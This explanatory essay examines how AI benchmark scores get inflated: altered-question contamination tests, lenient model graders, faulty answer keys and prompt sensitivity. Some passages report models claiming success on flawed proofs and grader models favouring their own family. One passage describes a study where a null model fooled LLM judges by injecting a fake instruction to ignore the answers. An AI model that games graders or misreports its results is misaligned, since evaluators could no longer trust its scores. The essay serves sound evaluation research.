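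The researchers, most of them at Apple, tested 25 models. For 21 of them, the score on the original questions was higher than the middle of the scores on the 50 altered versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing only the names, which had little effect. Each model's score also varied from version to version, by more than 12 points for Google's Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that contamination might explain the drop. They also hypothesized that the models were "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead copied steps from their training data.

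Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) used the paper as a case study in why evaluations need basic statistics. Scores can vary between versions of a test by chance alone. If a model's true success rate is 80%, its score on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores would typically be about 18 points apart. The expected gap should be somewhat smaller here because every version contained the same mixture of easy and hard templates. Ranges of 12 and 15 points are therefore about what chance would produce if a model reasoned equally well on every version.

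The count of 21 models out of 25 looks like stronger evidence, but the results are not independent, because all 25 models took the same 100 original questions. A split that uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tries if each model were independently as likely to score higher on the originals as on the variants. But if the original questions happened to be slightly easier, nearly every model would score higher on them.

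Some evidence suggests that the original questions were easier than the variants. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the variants contained systematically larger numbers, although Mirzadeh's group had tried to keep the ranges close. They also retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that gives each template its own level of difficulty and doesn't treat 50 variants of one question as 50 separate pieces of evidence. Only 8 models' scores differed significantly between originals and variants, and half of those differences were no longer significant after the analysis allowed for the larger numbers.

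Długosz's group then gave those eight models differently written sample solutions. Some of the new prompts asked for a short computer program to do the arithmetic. For five of the eight models, the drop in score was no longer significant under any of the four new prompts, so the original drop is poor evidence about whether those models can reason.

The drop was probably real in some models. Luck alone would produce one significant result in 20, and Długosz and colleagues found eight. With only 100 original questions, they could also have missed a real drop of a few points. But their results undermine the general claim about language models, because the drop seems to have affected only some small models and to have had different causes in different ones. For GPT-4o, the drop was negligible even in 2024.

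The most quoted result came from another alteration. Mirzadeh and colleagues added a remark to each question that sounded relevant but was meant to have no effect on the answer. Scores fell by up to 65%, and GPT-4o's went from 94.9% to 63.0%. It is unclear whether all the remarks were irrelevant. The original set of questions is not public, but a replication in March 2026 used 945 new ones, with remarks written by Claude Opus 4.6, and found a similar fall. In one basketball question, the remark was that three of a player's baskets had later turned out to be worth two points instead of three. A careful student would adjust the total and lose the mark, because the answer key ignores the correction.

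GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 remarks clearly irrelevant. On questions with those remarks, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. A stricter filter probably also keeps the remarks that are easiest to ignore, but the drops were also no longer significant with the remarks Opus judged clearly irrelevant, which were about three times as many. The original study also tested GPT-4o, so better models can't fully explain the smaller drops. Much of the original drop may have come from ambiguous questions.

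### Changing the words or the options

Questions that contain no numbers can be altered by rewording them. Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions in two ways. One version used different words, and the other referred to people and things indirectly, by an associated property or event. The average score of six models fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the reworded questions and 54.5% on the indirect ones.

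An indirect description would lower anyone's score, because the reader has to work out who or what it refers to before starting on the answer. On the plainly reworded questions, GPT-4o, which did the rewording, gained 9 points, while four of the other five models scored lower than they had on the originals. The only other model to improve was DeepSeek-R1, whose results looked like a technical fault. GPT-4o may find its own phrasing easier to follow, or it may have simplified questions it had trouble with. Each model answered about 100 questions, so some of these shifts may also be noise.

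In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi and colleagues replaced the right option in 100 multiple-choice questions from a medical benchmark with "None of the other answers". A model that worked out the diagnosis would find it missing and choose the new option, while one that relied on familiar patterns might pick a plausible wrong answer. A clinician then checked whether the altered questions still made sense, which left 68.

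| Model | Drop on the 68 altered questions |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.8 points |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 16.2 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.5 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 36.8 points |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 38.2 points |

These drops are large even for a sample of 68 questions, but the alteration also makes the task harder. Medical questions often ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, so a candidate can answer by picking the best option listed. To choose "none", the candidate has to be confident that every other option is wrong. Doctors would probably lose marks too, and without their scores on both versions, nobody can tell how much of GPT-4o's 37-point drop is due to the harder task.

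The differences between models are more informative, because the alteration was the same for all six. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which lost the least, are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They may have relied less on familiar patterns or been more likely to reject all the options, and the table is consistent with both explanations.

### What a second model can show

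Comparing two models' drops is a control comparison. If the new questions are harder by the same amount for both models, subtracting one drop from the other removes the difficulty:

difference between the drops = difference in inflation.

Ideally, the control is a model that can't have seen the old questions, so its whole drop in score on the new ones measures their added difficulty. GPT-2 was such a control for GSM1k. Without one, the comparison shows only which score was more inflated, because two equally inflated scores drop by the same amount, just as two uninflated scores do.

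MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo released in October 2026, alters 89 programming tasks from another benchmark, DeepSWE, by changing the requirements or the starting code. One change requires lower-case file names. According to Epoch AI, people wrote DeepSWE's 113 tasks from scratch and never contributed the solutions to the public projects the tasks are based on, which limits contamination, though tuning to the benchmark is still possible. *MaxxBench* reports that small changes sharply reduced the scores of many models, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a replication with two of those models, using four attempts per original task and two per altered one.

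| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |

The replication interprets the drops as a sign that leading models may be overfitted to particular benchmarks. Assuming every attempt is independent, the standard error of each drop is about 4 points, so both drops are probably real. But they differ by only 2.5 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 6, so the comparison gives no good evidence that Kimi's score was more inflated than DeepSeek's, even though Kimi is the model that seemed to know hidden test rules on Terminal-Bench.

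Harder questions could account for nearly all of the score drops in the table. Suppose each alteration adds one more thing to get right, and each model gets it right 82% of the time. With no inflation in the original scores, Kimi's expected score would be 0.838 × 0.82, or 68.7%, and DeepSeek's would be 62.2%. Both are within a point of the measured scores.

That calculation doesn't rule out tuning to the benchmark. It is odd that a model able to complete a long programming job fails nearly one time in five at something like writing file names in lower case. If both developers had tuned their models to DeepSWE or very similar tasks, both models might reproduce the patterns they learned in training and miss the change, and their scores would again drop by similar amounts.

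Subtracting one model's drop from the other's is not a neutral comparison, because the two models started from different scores. Their scores fell by similar amounts, 15.8 points for Kimi and 13.3 for DeepSeek. But Kimi's failure rate roughly doubled, from 16.2% to 32.0%, while DeepSeek's rose by about half, from 24.2% to 37.5%. A control model is most useful when its original score is close to that of the model being tested.

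Other evidence could separate the explanations. The failed attempts would show whether a model had carried out the original requirement instead of the altered one, as Kimi did on Terminal-Bench. Programmers who had seen neither version could attempt both, to check whether the altered one is harder. Better still, benchmark developers could write two versions of every task at the start and choose at random which to publish. Neither set would be harder on average, so any later gap between them would be due to inflation or luck. This design would still miss tuning that raised scores equally on both versions.

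### Benchmarks that renew their questions

Some benchmarks replace their questions regularly, so every edition is a retest. Tan and colleagues name LiveBench, which uses recently released questions, and LiveCodeBench, which uses recently released programming problems. Their own benchmark uses newly published text instead of questions. In July 2026 they collected 7,000 samples, including fiction, news, scientific papers and computer code, and measured how well 80 models predicted them. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits a computer needs to store it with the model's help, so they report the compressed size as a percentage of the original. Models with better compression also tended to score higher on MMLU, though predicting text is a different task from answering an exam.

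A recent date doesn't guarantee that a question is absent from the training data, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. A new exam question can repeat an old idea with different numbers, and new code often includes passages copied from old code. Training dates are also uncertain, since post-training can continue for months after the pre-training data was collected. Keeping questions private doesn't fully solve the problem, because testing commercial models on GSM1k still required Scale AI to send the questions to the companies that ran them. Scale AI believed the companies would not train on the questions, but withheld a few in case they did.

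Renewing a benchmark also makes its scores hard to compare over time. In October 2026, the software company Cognition released a new, deliberately harder edition of its programming benchmark (*FrontierCode 2.0*, 2026). On average, the model solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1, and the grading is stricter.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop |
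|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 points |

SWE-2 lost 26 points and went from third place to last. Its drop was nearly three times that of Claude Opus 5.5, but much closer to those of the three models that had scored slightly below it, which lost 19 to 23 points. Larger tasks may simply separate the strongest models from the rest better than the older, smaller tasks did. Some of SWE-2's drop may be due to an inflated score on the old version, but these scores can't show how much.

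The usual remedy is to run older models on each new edition, so that the change in their scores shows how much harder the new edition is. This works only while those models remain available, and companies withdraw them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Fixed benchmarks avoid this problem but become less useful over time. OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro after 18 months.

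*Humanity's First Exam*, from Google DeepMind, includes variants by design. Its 544 simple questions come in families of four related ones, and only about a fifth are public. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family. These figures use different scoring rules, so the gap between them does not by itself show that models memorized leaked questions. A model that makes random mistakes on 3% of questions would get all four questions in a family right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues present the gap as a measure of reliability, and most of the remaining mistakes were in reading images.

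## Lenient grading and faulty answer keys

Testing a model on new questions can expose memorized answers but not lenient grading, because a lenient grader will be as lenient on the new questions as on the old ones.

Suppose a model answers a share p of the questions correctly. If the grader rejects a share r of its right answers and accepts a share f of its wrong ones, the reported score is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f.

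If a grader accepts every right answer and one in five wrong answers, a model that answers 30% of the questions correctly scores 44%, while one that answers 90% correctly scores 92%. Lenient marking raises weak models' scores most, which narrows the gap between weak and strong models.

### A perfect score at MIT

In June 2023, Zhang, Florin and colleagues reported in *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* that GPT-4 had achieved a perfect score on questions from the courses required for MIT's degrees in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. They had collected 4,550 questions with solutions from problem sets and exams, and drawn a random test set of 288 that didn't involve images. GPT-4 both answered the questions and marked the answers by comparing them with the official solutions.

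GPT-4 scored 90% on its own, 93% once the prompt included solved examples, 95% when told to reason step by step, 97% when told to criticize its own answers, and 100% when answering as various experts. After the first stage, it retried only the questions where the grader had not yet accepted an answer, so the score could never fall.

Three MIT undergraduates, Raunak Chowdhuri, Neil Deshmukh and David Koplow, found the paper on June 16, the day after it appeared, and became suspicious within an hour. In *What follows is a critical analysis*, they compare GPT-4 to a student who gets the answers just before the test. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2023) reproduces much of their code and evidence in *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑!*.

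At least ten of the test questions could not be solved from the information given. One was a variation on "problem 2", which was missing. Another required a computer terminal, which GPT-4 didn't have. A few entries were just statements with no question. The unsolvable entries made up about 4% of the test. A model working from the questions alone could have scored at most 96% with a strict grader, so the perfect score was a sign that something had gone wrong.

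The solved examples were one source of help. For each test question, the software found the three most similar questions in the collection and put them in the prompt with their solutions. This common technique is fair if the examples differ enough from the question. But the students measured the longest run of text that each question shared with its examples, and found that many examples were nearly identical to the test question and some matched it word for word, with its solution attached.

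Repeated attempts were another problem. According to the published code, GPT-4 played three experts per question. Each expert had up to three tries with different prompts and, if the grader rejected them all, two more after a round of self-criticism, which allowed up to 15 graded answers per question. One of the self-criticism prompts also told the model that its previous answer was incorrect, information that was available only because the grader had the official solution.

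Counting a question as solved if any of several attempts succeeds can be a legitimate scoring rule, but students' exams aren't graded that way. About 16% of the MIT test was multiple choice. Someone who guesses at random each time on a four-option question has a 98.7% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁵) of choosing the right answer at least once in 15 tries.

Retrying also gives the grader more chances to make a mistake. Suppose GPT-4 accepted one bad answer in ten. If those mistakes were independent, it would have a 79% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵) of accepting at least one of 15 bad answers. A grader that seems fairly reliable on single answers can be nearly useless when the model keeps submitting answers until the grader accepts one.

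The code swapped two inputs in the basic prompt, putting the exam question where an expert's name belonged and the name where the question belonged. GPT-4 still received the question, but the mistake probably lowered its score.

The students then ran GPT-4 again with a single attempt per question and no examples, and began marking the answers by hand, helped by volunteers with PhD-level expertise. Of the first 96 answers, about 58% were correct, 32% were incorrect, and the rest were invalid or mostly correct. Counting all of the rest as correct would give GPT-4 about 68%, well short of the 90% that the paper reports for GPT-4 without any extra help. The standard error is about five points, so chance can't explain the gap. But Chowdhuri and colleagues described their marks as preliminary, and because the answers came from a new run, the original grading may not account for the whole gap.

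Iddo Drori, the co-author who had posted the paper, withdrew it on June 24. The stated reason was that the team had not received permission to release the data, not the marking. The same day, three MIT professors among the co-authors issued a statement, quoted by Wccftech, that said "no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree." They also said that Drori had posted the paper without the consent of many co-authors and despite warnings about problems that needed correcting.

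That last line went further than the audit's findings. Chowdhuri said the criticism concerned the paper's methods and didn't show that language models can't pass MIT's courses. The students had shown that the 100% score was unsupported and had a rough first estimate of what GPT-4 could do unaided.

### Unclear answers left out of the count

Careful marking can still produce an inflated score if the total leaves out some answers. In *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, on 350 sample questions from the three exams that American doctors take to get a licence. Two physicians independently marked each answer as accurate, inaccurate or indeterminate, and a third settled disagreements. The physicians agreed well with each other, so the marking looks sound.

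The researchers then calculated each score twice, once with the indeterminate answers left out and once with them included. On the first exam, Step 1, when ChatGPT had to answer without seeing the options, those scores were 75.0% and 45.4%. There were 119 questions, and the only whole numbers that fit both percentages are 54 correct answers and 47 indeterminate ones:

54 / (119 − 47) = 54 / 72 = 75.0%

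54 / 119 = 45.4%.

The pass mark varies from year to year but is about 60%, so ChatGPT scores well above it by one calculation and well below it by the other. The same arithmetic gives the counts for the other two exams.

| Exam, questions asked without options | Questions | Correct | Indeterminate | Score without indeterminate answers | Score with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 119 | 54 | 47 | 75.0% | 45.4% |
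| Step 2CK | 109 | 59 | 13 | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Step 3 | 122 | 75 | 13 | 68.8% | 61.5% |

(The paper prints 102 questions for Step 2CK, but both its percentages and its total of 350 fit 109.)

Kung and colleagues also asked the questions in two multiple-choice formats, one of which used the wording that real candidates see. Across three exams and three formats, ChatGPT scored above 60% in six of nine cases when indeterminate answers were excluded, and in one of nine when they were included.

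The paper reports both sets of scores, but its discussion switches between them. Its statement that ChatGPT scored above 50% on all the exams is true only if indeterminate answers are excluded. Its observation that ChatGPT tended to do worst on Step 1 depends on including them, since without them the 75% on Step 1 is the highest score in the study. The abstract describes the performance as "at or near the passing threshold for all three exams", which is hard to reconcile with a score of 45%.

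Counting every unclear answer as wrong may be slightly harsh, because a candidate who is unsure will still pick an option. On the Step 1 questions in their original wording, ChatGPT gave 43 correct answers and 42 indeterminate ones. With five options per question, random guessing would have gotten about eight of those 42 right and raised the score from 36% to 43%. Leaving out the indeterminate answers gives 56%, which assumes that ChatGPT would have done as well on those questions as on the ones it clearly answered.

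### Right answers without a proof

Many mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, so a model can get full marks for a lucky guess or a flawed argument. By early 2025, leading models did about as well as top human contestants on the AIME, where every answer is a number. Students who do well on it can qualify for the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which requires full proofs.

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested leading models on the six problems of the 2025 USAMO, starting within hours of the problems' release. Each model tried every problem four times. The four judges had all been on their country's International Mathematical Olympiad team or reached the last stage of selection for it. Two of them independently marked each solution out of seven points, with partial credit for real progress.

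The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 did best of the eleven models, with an average of 12.6 points out of 42. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 10.3, OpenAI's o3 got 9.1 and its o4-mini got 8.0. The other seven got 2 points or fewer, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks.

Problem 5 shows how much the marking rule matters. It asks for which whole numbers k a certain formula gives a whole number for every n. When n is 2, the formula gives (2 + 2ᵏ)/3, which is a whole number only if k is even, so one line rules out every odd k. A few more trials suggest, correctly, that every even k works. A grader checking only the final answer would give full marks to anyone who stopped there. The hard part is proving that even values work for every n, and no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of seven on the problem.

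The judges often saw models check a few small cases and then assert the general rule. Petrov and colleagues note that this habit can help a model when only the final number is graded. They also found solutions that dismissed a crucial step as trivial. Human contestants usually know when they haven't solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed success. The researchers mention only two exceptions, both attempts by o3.

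Checking only the final answer can also lower a model's score. On problem 5, Alibaba's QwQ worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition but gave only 2 as its boxed final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a single boxed result.

The judging was strict but not fully blind. Petrov's team added five of the models after the first round of marking, so the judges had some idea which solutions came from these models. The top four models were all among those five, and three of them were released after the problems were public. If either fact made a difference, it probably raised the top models' scores.

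### What model graders get wrong

Human experts are slow and expensive, so Petrov's team also had models mark the same solutions. Each model received the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a marked answer. The figures are average totals out of 42.

| Model that wrote the proofs | Human judges | Marked by o3-mini | Marked by Claude 3.7 | Marked by o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
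| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 | 19.3 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 21.3 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 19.0 | 18.4 | 2.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 7.1 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 11.1 |
| Average of all 11 models | 4.6 | 18.7 | 17.5 | 9.4 |

The researchers report that model graders inflated scores by a factor of up to 22. That figure comes from o3-mini's marking of its own proofs, to which it gave 19.5 points and the judges gave 0.9. o3-mini gave about 19 points to most of the models, good or bad, so the figure doesn't show that it favoured its own work. The factor is so large mainly because the true score was close to zero. o3-mini added more points to QwQ's score than to its own, and ranked QwQ first although the judges had placed it near the bottom. As the formula for lenient marking predicts, the weak models gained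 most and the ranking largely disappeared.

The o4-mini grader came much closer to the judges but favoured its own family. It gave OpenAI's four models an average of 8.5 points more than the judges did, and the other seven only 2.8 points more. It also ranked its own proofs first, while the judges had ranked them fourth. Petrov and colleagues estimated that it gave OpenAI's answers 41.3% more points. By the same measure, Claude 3.7 gave them 8.1% more, and o3-mini, also an OpenAI model, gave them slightly fewer, so a model doesn't always prefer answers from its own developer. When it does, the cause may be shared blind spots, since a model that makes a faulty step when writing a proof will probably accept the same step when marking one.

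These graders are from the first half of 2025, and newer models may well mark better. The comparison is still a good way to check any grader. Experts mark a sample of the same answers, and the tester then looks at how large the grader's errors are and which models benefit from them.

Graders also respond to features unrelated to quality. Several popular benchmarks have a model compare two chatbots' answers to everyday requests and pick the better one. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) mentioned known biases related to length and style, and found that GPT-4 often preferred whichever answer came first. They then tested how far a cheat could exploit such weaknesses, using a "null model", a few lines of code that returned the same text for every request.

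Texts declaring that the answer was accurate, relevant and complete won less than 1% of comparisons on a benchmark called AlpacaEval 2.0. A text that imitated the layout of the grader's instructions did work. It contained an instruction to ignore the answers above, then a fake request, "Output nothing", followed by two empty answers. If the grader mistook these for the real ones, it was comparing two identical answers and tended to pick the first, which the text had labelled as the null model's. The same text still led the grader to pick the null model when the benchmark presented the answers in the opposite order.

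This text alone won 76.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, after the benchmark's adjustment for length. Zheng and colleagues raised the rate to 86.5% by putting a string of gibberish in front of the text, which they refined by trial and error against GPT-4. The best verified result from a genuine model was 57.5%. The cheat also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, where the leading model had 82.6, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the leader had 8.96. The researchers prepared the cheat without using any of the benchmarks' own requests, so keeping those requests secret would not have prevented it.

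AlpacaEval 2.0 corrects for graders' preference for long answers, which raised the null model's score because its text was short. The simpler version won 59.5% before the correction and 17 points more after it, though it never answered anything.

Zheng and colleagues don't accuse any developer of doing this, and a person who read even one of the answers would notice. Their experiment shows that a high score from a model grader does not, by itself, prove that the answers were good. The more realistic, milder danger is that a developer who trains a model to score well with a particular grader may teach it to produce whatever that grader happens to score highly.

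### Olympiad proofs under strict marking

The poor results on the 2025 USAMO were out of date within months. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a gold medal. IMO coordinators marked Google DeepMind's solutions. OpenAI had three former medallists mark its solutions independently and agree on the scores. Both systems wrote full proofs in ordinary language, so they faced the same kind of marking under which earlier models had earned a few points.

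*RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0, from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu (also called RedNote), scored 42 out of 42 at the olympiad in July 2026. According to *Наздогнав людей* (InternetUA, 2026), companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished and had to submit solutions by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned human help and that the olympiad's organizers marked the solutions. Huawei also announced a perfect score for its system Celia. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got a perfect score.

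InternetUA also mentions an informal test by Deedy Das, an investor, who gave the same problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot and reported 42 points for each. This is weaker evidence than official marking, but the olympiad's own markers also gave full marks, so lenient grading cannot explain the improvement since early 2025.

Computer-checked proofs remove the human grader. The model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program verifies every step. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one, but persuasive writing earns no credit. Petrov and colleagues consider this too harsh for an exam, since a mostly correct proof can fail because of a small slip. Models now meet this standard on research problems. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, both with versions for Lean,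 as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. VP ≠ VNP is a major conjecture about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

Programming benchmarks also use automatic checks, but usually much weaker ones. They run the model's code on some sample inputs and compare the output with the expected result. For example, a model's program for finding the median of a list might omit the special step needed when the list has an even number of items. The program still passes if every test list has an odd number.

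*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Jiawei Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on HumanEval by giving it about 80 times as many tests. The extra tests caught many wrong programs that the original ones had accepted, and some models' pass rates fell by more than a quarter. The problems and models were the same, so the fall can't be due to harder questions.

Tests can be too narrow as well as too weak. The SWE-bench Verified task whose tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not mention would reject a working solution that used any other name. If a benchmark has both faults, its score could be too high or too low, and adding more tests of the same kind would not show which.

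### Wrong answers in the key

Even a perfectly consistent grader is only as good as the answer key. If the key is wrong for a share e of the questions, then

score = (1 − e)p + e·w,

where p is the model's accuracy on the other questions and w is how often it gives the same wrong answer as the key. A strong model rarely does, so the errors pull its score down. With 6% of the key wrong, a model that gets 95% of the other questions right and never matches a wrong key scores 89%.

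Errors in an answer key raise a model's score only if, on the affected questions, the model gives the key's wrong answer more often than the correct one. This can happen when a weak model repeats a common misconception that the key's writer also held, or when a model has memorized the key, including its errors. A strong model that repeatedly gives the key's wrong answers where an expert would answer differently was probably trained on the test.

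*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) reports a manual check of 5,700 MMLU questions and estimates that 6.5% of all the test's questions contain an error. In virology, the check found problems with 57% of the questions examined. Some faulty questions have the wrong answer in the key, while others are unclear or have more than one right answer. A model can still match the key on unclear or multiple-answer questions, so 93.5% is not a strict ceiling. But once several models score around 90%, a difference of a point or two between them may reflect how they handle faulty questions more than what they know.

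The problem is worse for tests made deliberately hard. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many disciplines, accepted a question only if leading models failed it. A question with a wrong answer key passes that filter easily, because a model that gives the true answer counts as failing. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys and that models can answer 80% of the sound ones. Out of every 100 submissions, 19 sound questions and almost all 5 faulty ones survive the filter, so the error rate rises from 5% to about 21%.

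In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's makers reviewed questions in those fields and in health, and put the figure at about 18%. The two reviews used different standards for what counts as an error, and experts can reasonably disagree about questions at this level. If the 18% figure is right, a model that answered every question in those fields correctly would still lose nearly a fifth of the marks.

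The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. In October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured a score of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 on it. Comparing scores on the two versions can't show how much the faulty keys lowered the models' scores, because the refined version also has a different mix of questions. Measuring that effect would require regrading a model's old answers with a corrected key.

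## Choice of prompts, repeated attempts and selective reporting

The same model can get different scores on a benchmark if the tester changes the prompt, the settings (such as the temperature or the maximum length of an answer) or the scoring code. The tester also decides how many attempts the model gets and which results to publish.

### Three scores for one model

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on the AI company Hugging Face's website, noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored much lower there on MMLU than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the difference to the scoring code. Three widely used programs gave the model the same questions in nearly the same words, but each used a different method to determine which option the model had chosen.

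The original program, from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D and counted the most probable one as its answer. Stanford's program, HELM, used whatever the model would write next. If that was not one of the four letters, the model got no mark, even if it had ranked the right letter above the other three. The Harness, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of each whole answer, both the letter and the text after it.

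| Model | Original program | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Falcon-40B beat LLaMA-65B under the Harness but trailed it by seven or eight points under the other two programs. It isn't obvious which program was right. GPT-NeoX did no better than guessing when scored on its choice of letter, but got a third of the questions right when scored on the text of the options. It may have learned some answers without learning to match them to letters. Volunteers later changed the Harness to work like the original program.

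### Colons, spaces and capital letters

Writing a prompt involves choices that few people think about, such as whether a colon or a line break follows the word "Answer". Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much such choices affect scores. They sampled ten prompt formats for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The formats differed only in separators, spacing, capitalization and option numbering, while the solved examples in the prompt stayed the same. For each model and task, they recorded the spread, which is the best format's score minus the worst's.

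The median spread between the best and worst of ten prompt formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, tested with 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. With 1,000 questions per task, chance alone could put the best and worst of ten scores as much as five points apart on average. Chance could therefore account for much of the median spread, but not for spreads of 56 or 76 points.

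Formatting also changed which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two in a different format. In three quarters of those reversals, both results were statistically significant. In those cases, a tester who tried only one format would have found a significant difference without knowing that it depended on the format.

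### Are newer models less sensitive?

Some of the variation in scores between prompts can come from the scoring method. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions under 12 differently worded prompts. On a set of school science questions, Google's small Gemma-2 scored anywhere from 25% to 90% when software picked the option with the highest probability. When a model grader compared Gemma-2's written answers with the key, the standard deviation across prompts fell from 28 points to half a point. (The paper also gives a remaining range of 17 points, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation; 1.7 seems more likely.) On the MATH benchmark, a rule-based checker that recognized equivalent expressions gave results as stable as a model grader's.

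A model's total score can stay stable across prompts even when many of its individual answers change between right and wrong. Human annotators checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA-Diamond questions, and the model was right under all 12 prompts or wrong under all 12 on only 52% of them. For the four openly available models on that benchmark, better scoring raised the average correlation between rankings under different prompts from 0.15 to only 0.50. Hua and colleagues' headline figure of 0.90 includes three stronger commercial models, which are easier to tell apart from the rest.

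Measurements from 2026 mostly show small effects from prompt format, with a few sudden failures. In *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026), which tested electrical engineering calculations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within 5% of the right value in 37% or 38% of cases with each of four prompt formats. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested how well models follow long sets of instructions. Changing the format moved most models' scores by at most about 2.5 points, but Gemini Flash scored 18 points lower when 40 instructions were written as prose. This was a real failure and not a scoring error, because its replies often contained a fragment of its hidden reasoning instead of the essay.

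The answer format a prompt requires can also lower a model's score, as it did for Microsoft's Phi-4 in *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026). The prompt asked for answers in JSON, a structured data format, but Phi-4 usually put a formatting mark in front of them. The scoring software could read only 2.8% of the replies, and Phi-4's measured accuracy was 0.7%. Another model in the same test, Qwen-2.5-72B, was almost unaffected by format.

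Larger changes in question format can still affect strong models' scores. *AcuityBench* (2026) tested how well models judge medical urgency by presenting 527 clear cases both as exam questions and as conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 85.3% on the exam questions and 72.7% in the conversations, GPT-5.4 scored 77.2% on both, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 70.8% to 78.0%. Claude therefore led GPT-5.4 by about eight points on the exam questions but trailed it by more than four in the conversations.

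*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) finds that prompt sensitivity falls as models get larger, after training for chat, and when the prompt includes even one solved example. But *Promptception* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were more sensitive than mid-sized open models on questions about images, perhaps because they follow instructions more literally. These studies use different tasks and measures, so their results can't be combined to estimate a rate of improvement. Still, the huge swings of 2023 seem a poor guide to how most current models respond to punctuation.

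### One attempt, any attempt or a vote

A tester who lets a model answer each question k times can score the answers in several ways. The single-attempt score, often written pass@1, is the average share of attempts that are right. Pass@k counts a question as solved if at least one of the k attempts is right. Under majority voting, written maj@k or cons@k, the tester grades only the most common answer.

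If each attempt has a chance p of being right and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

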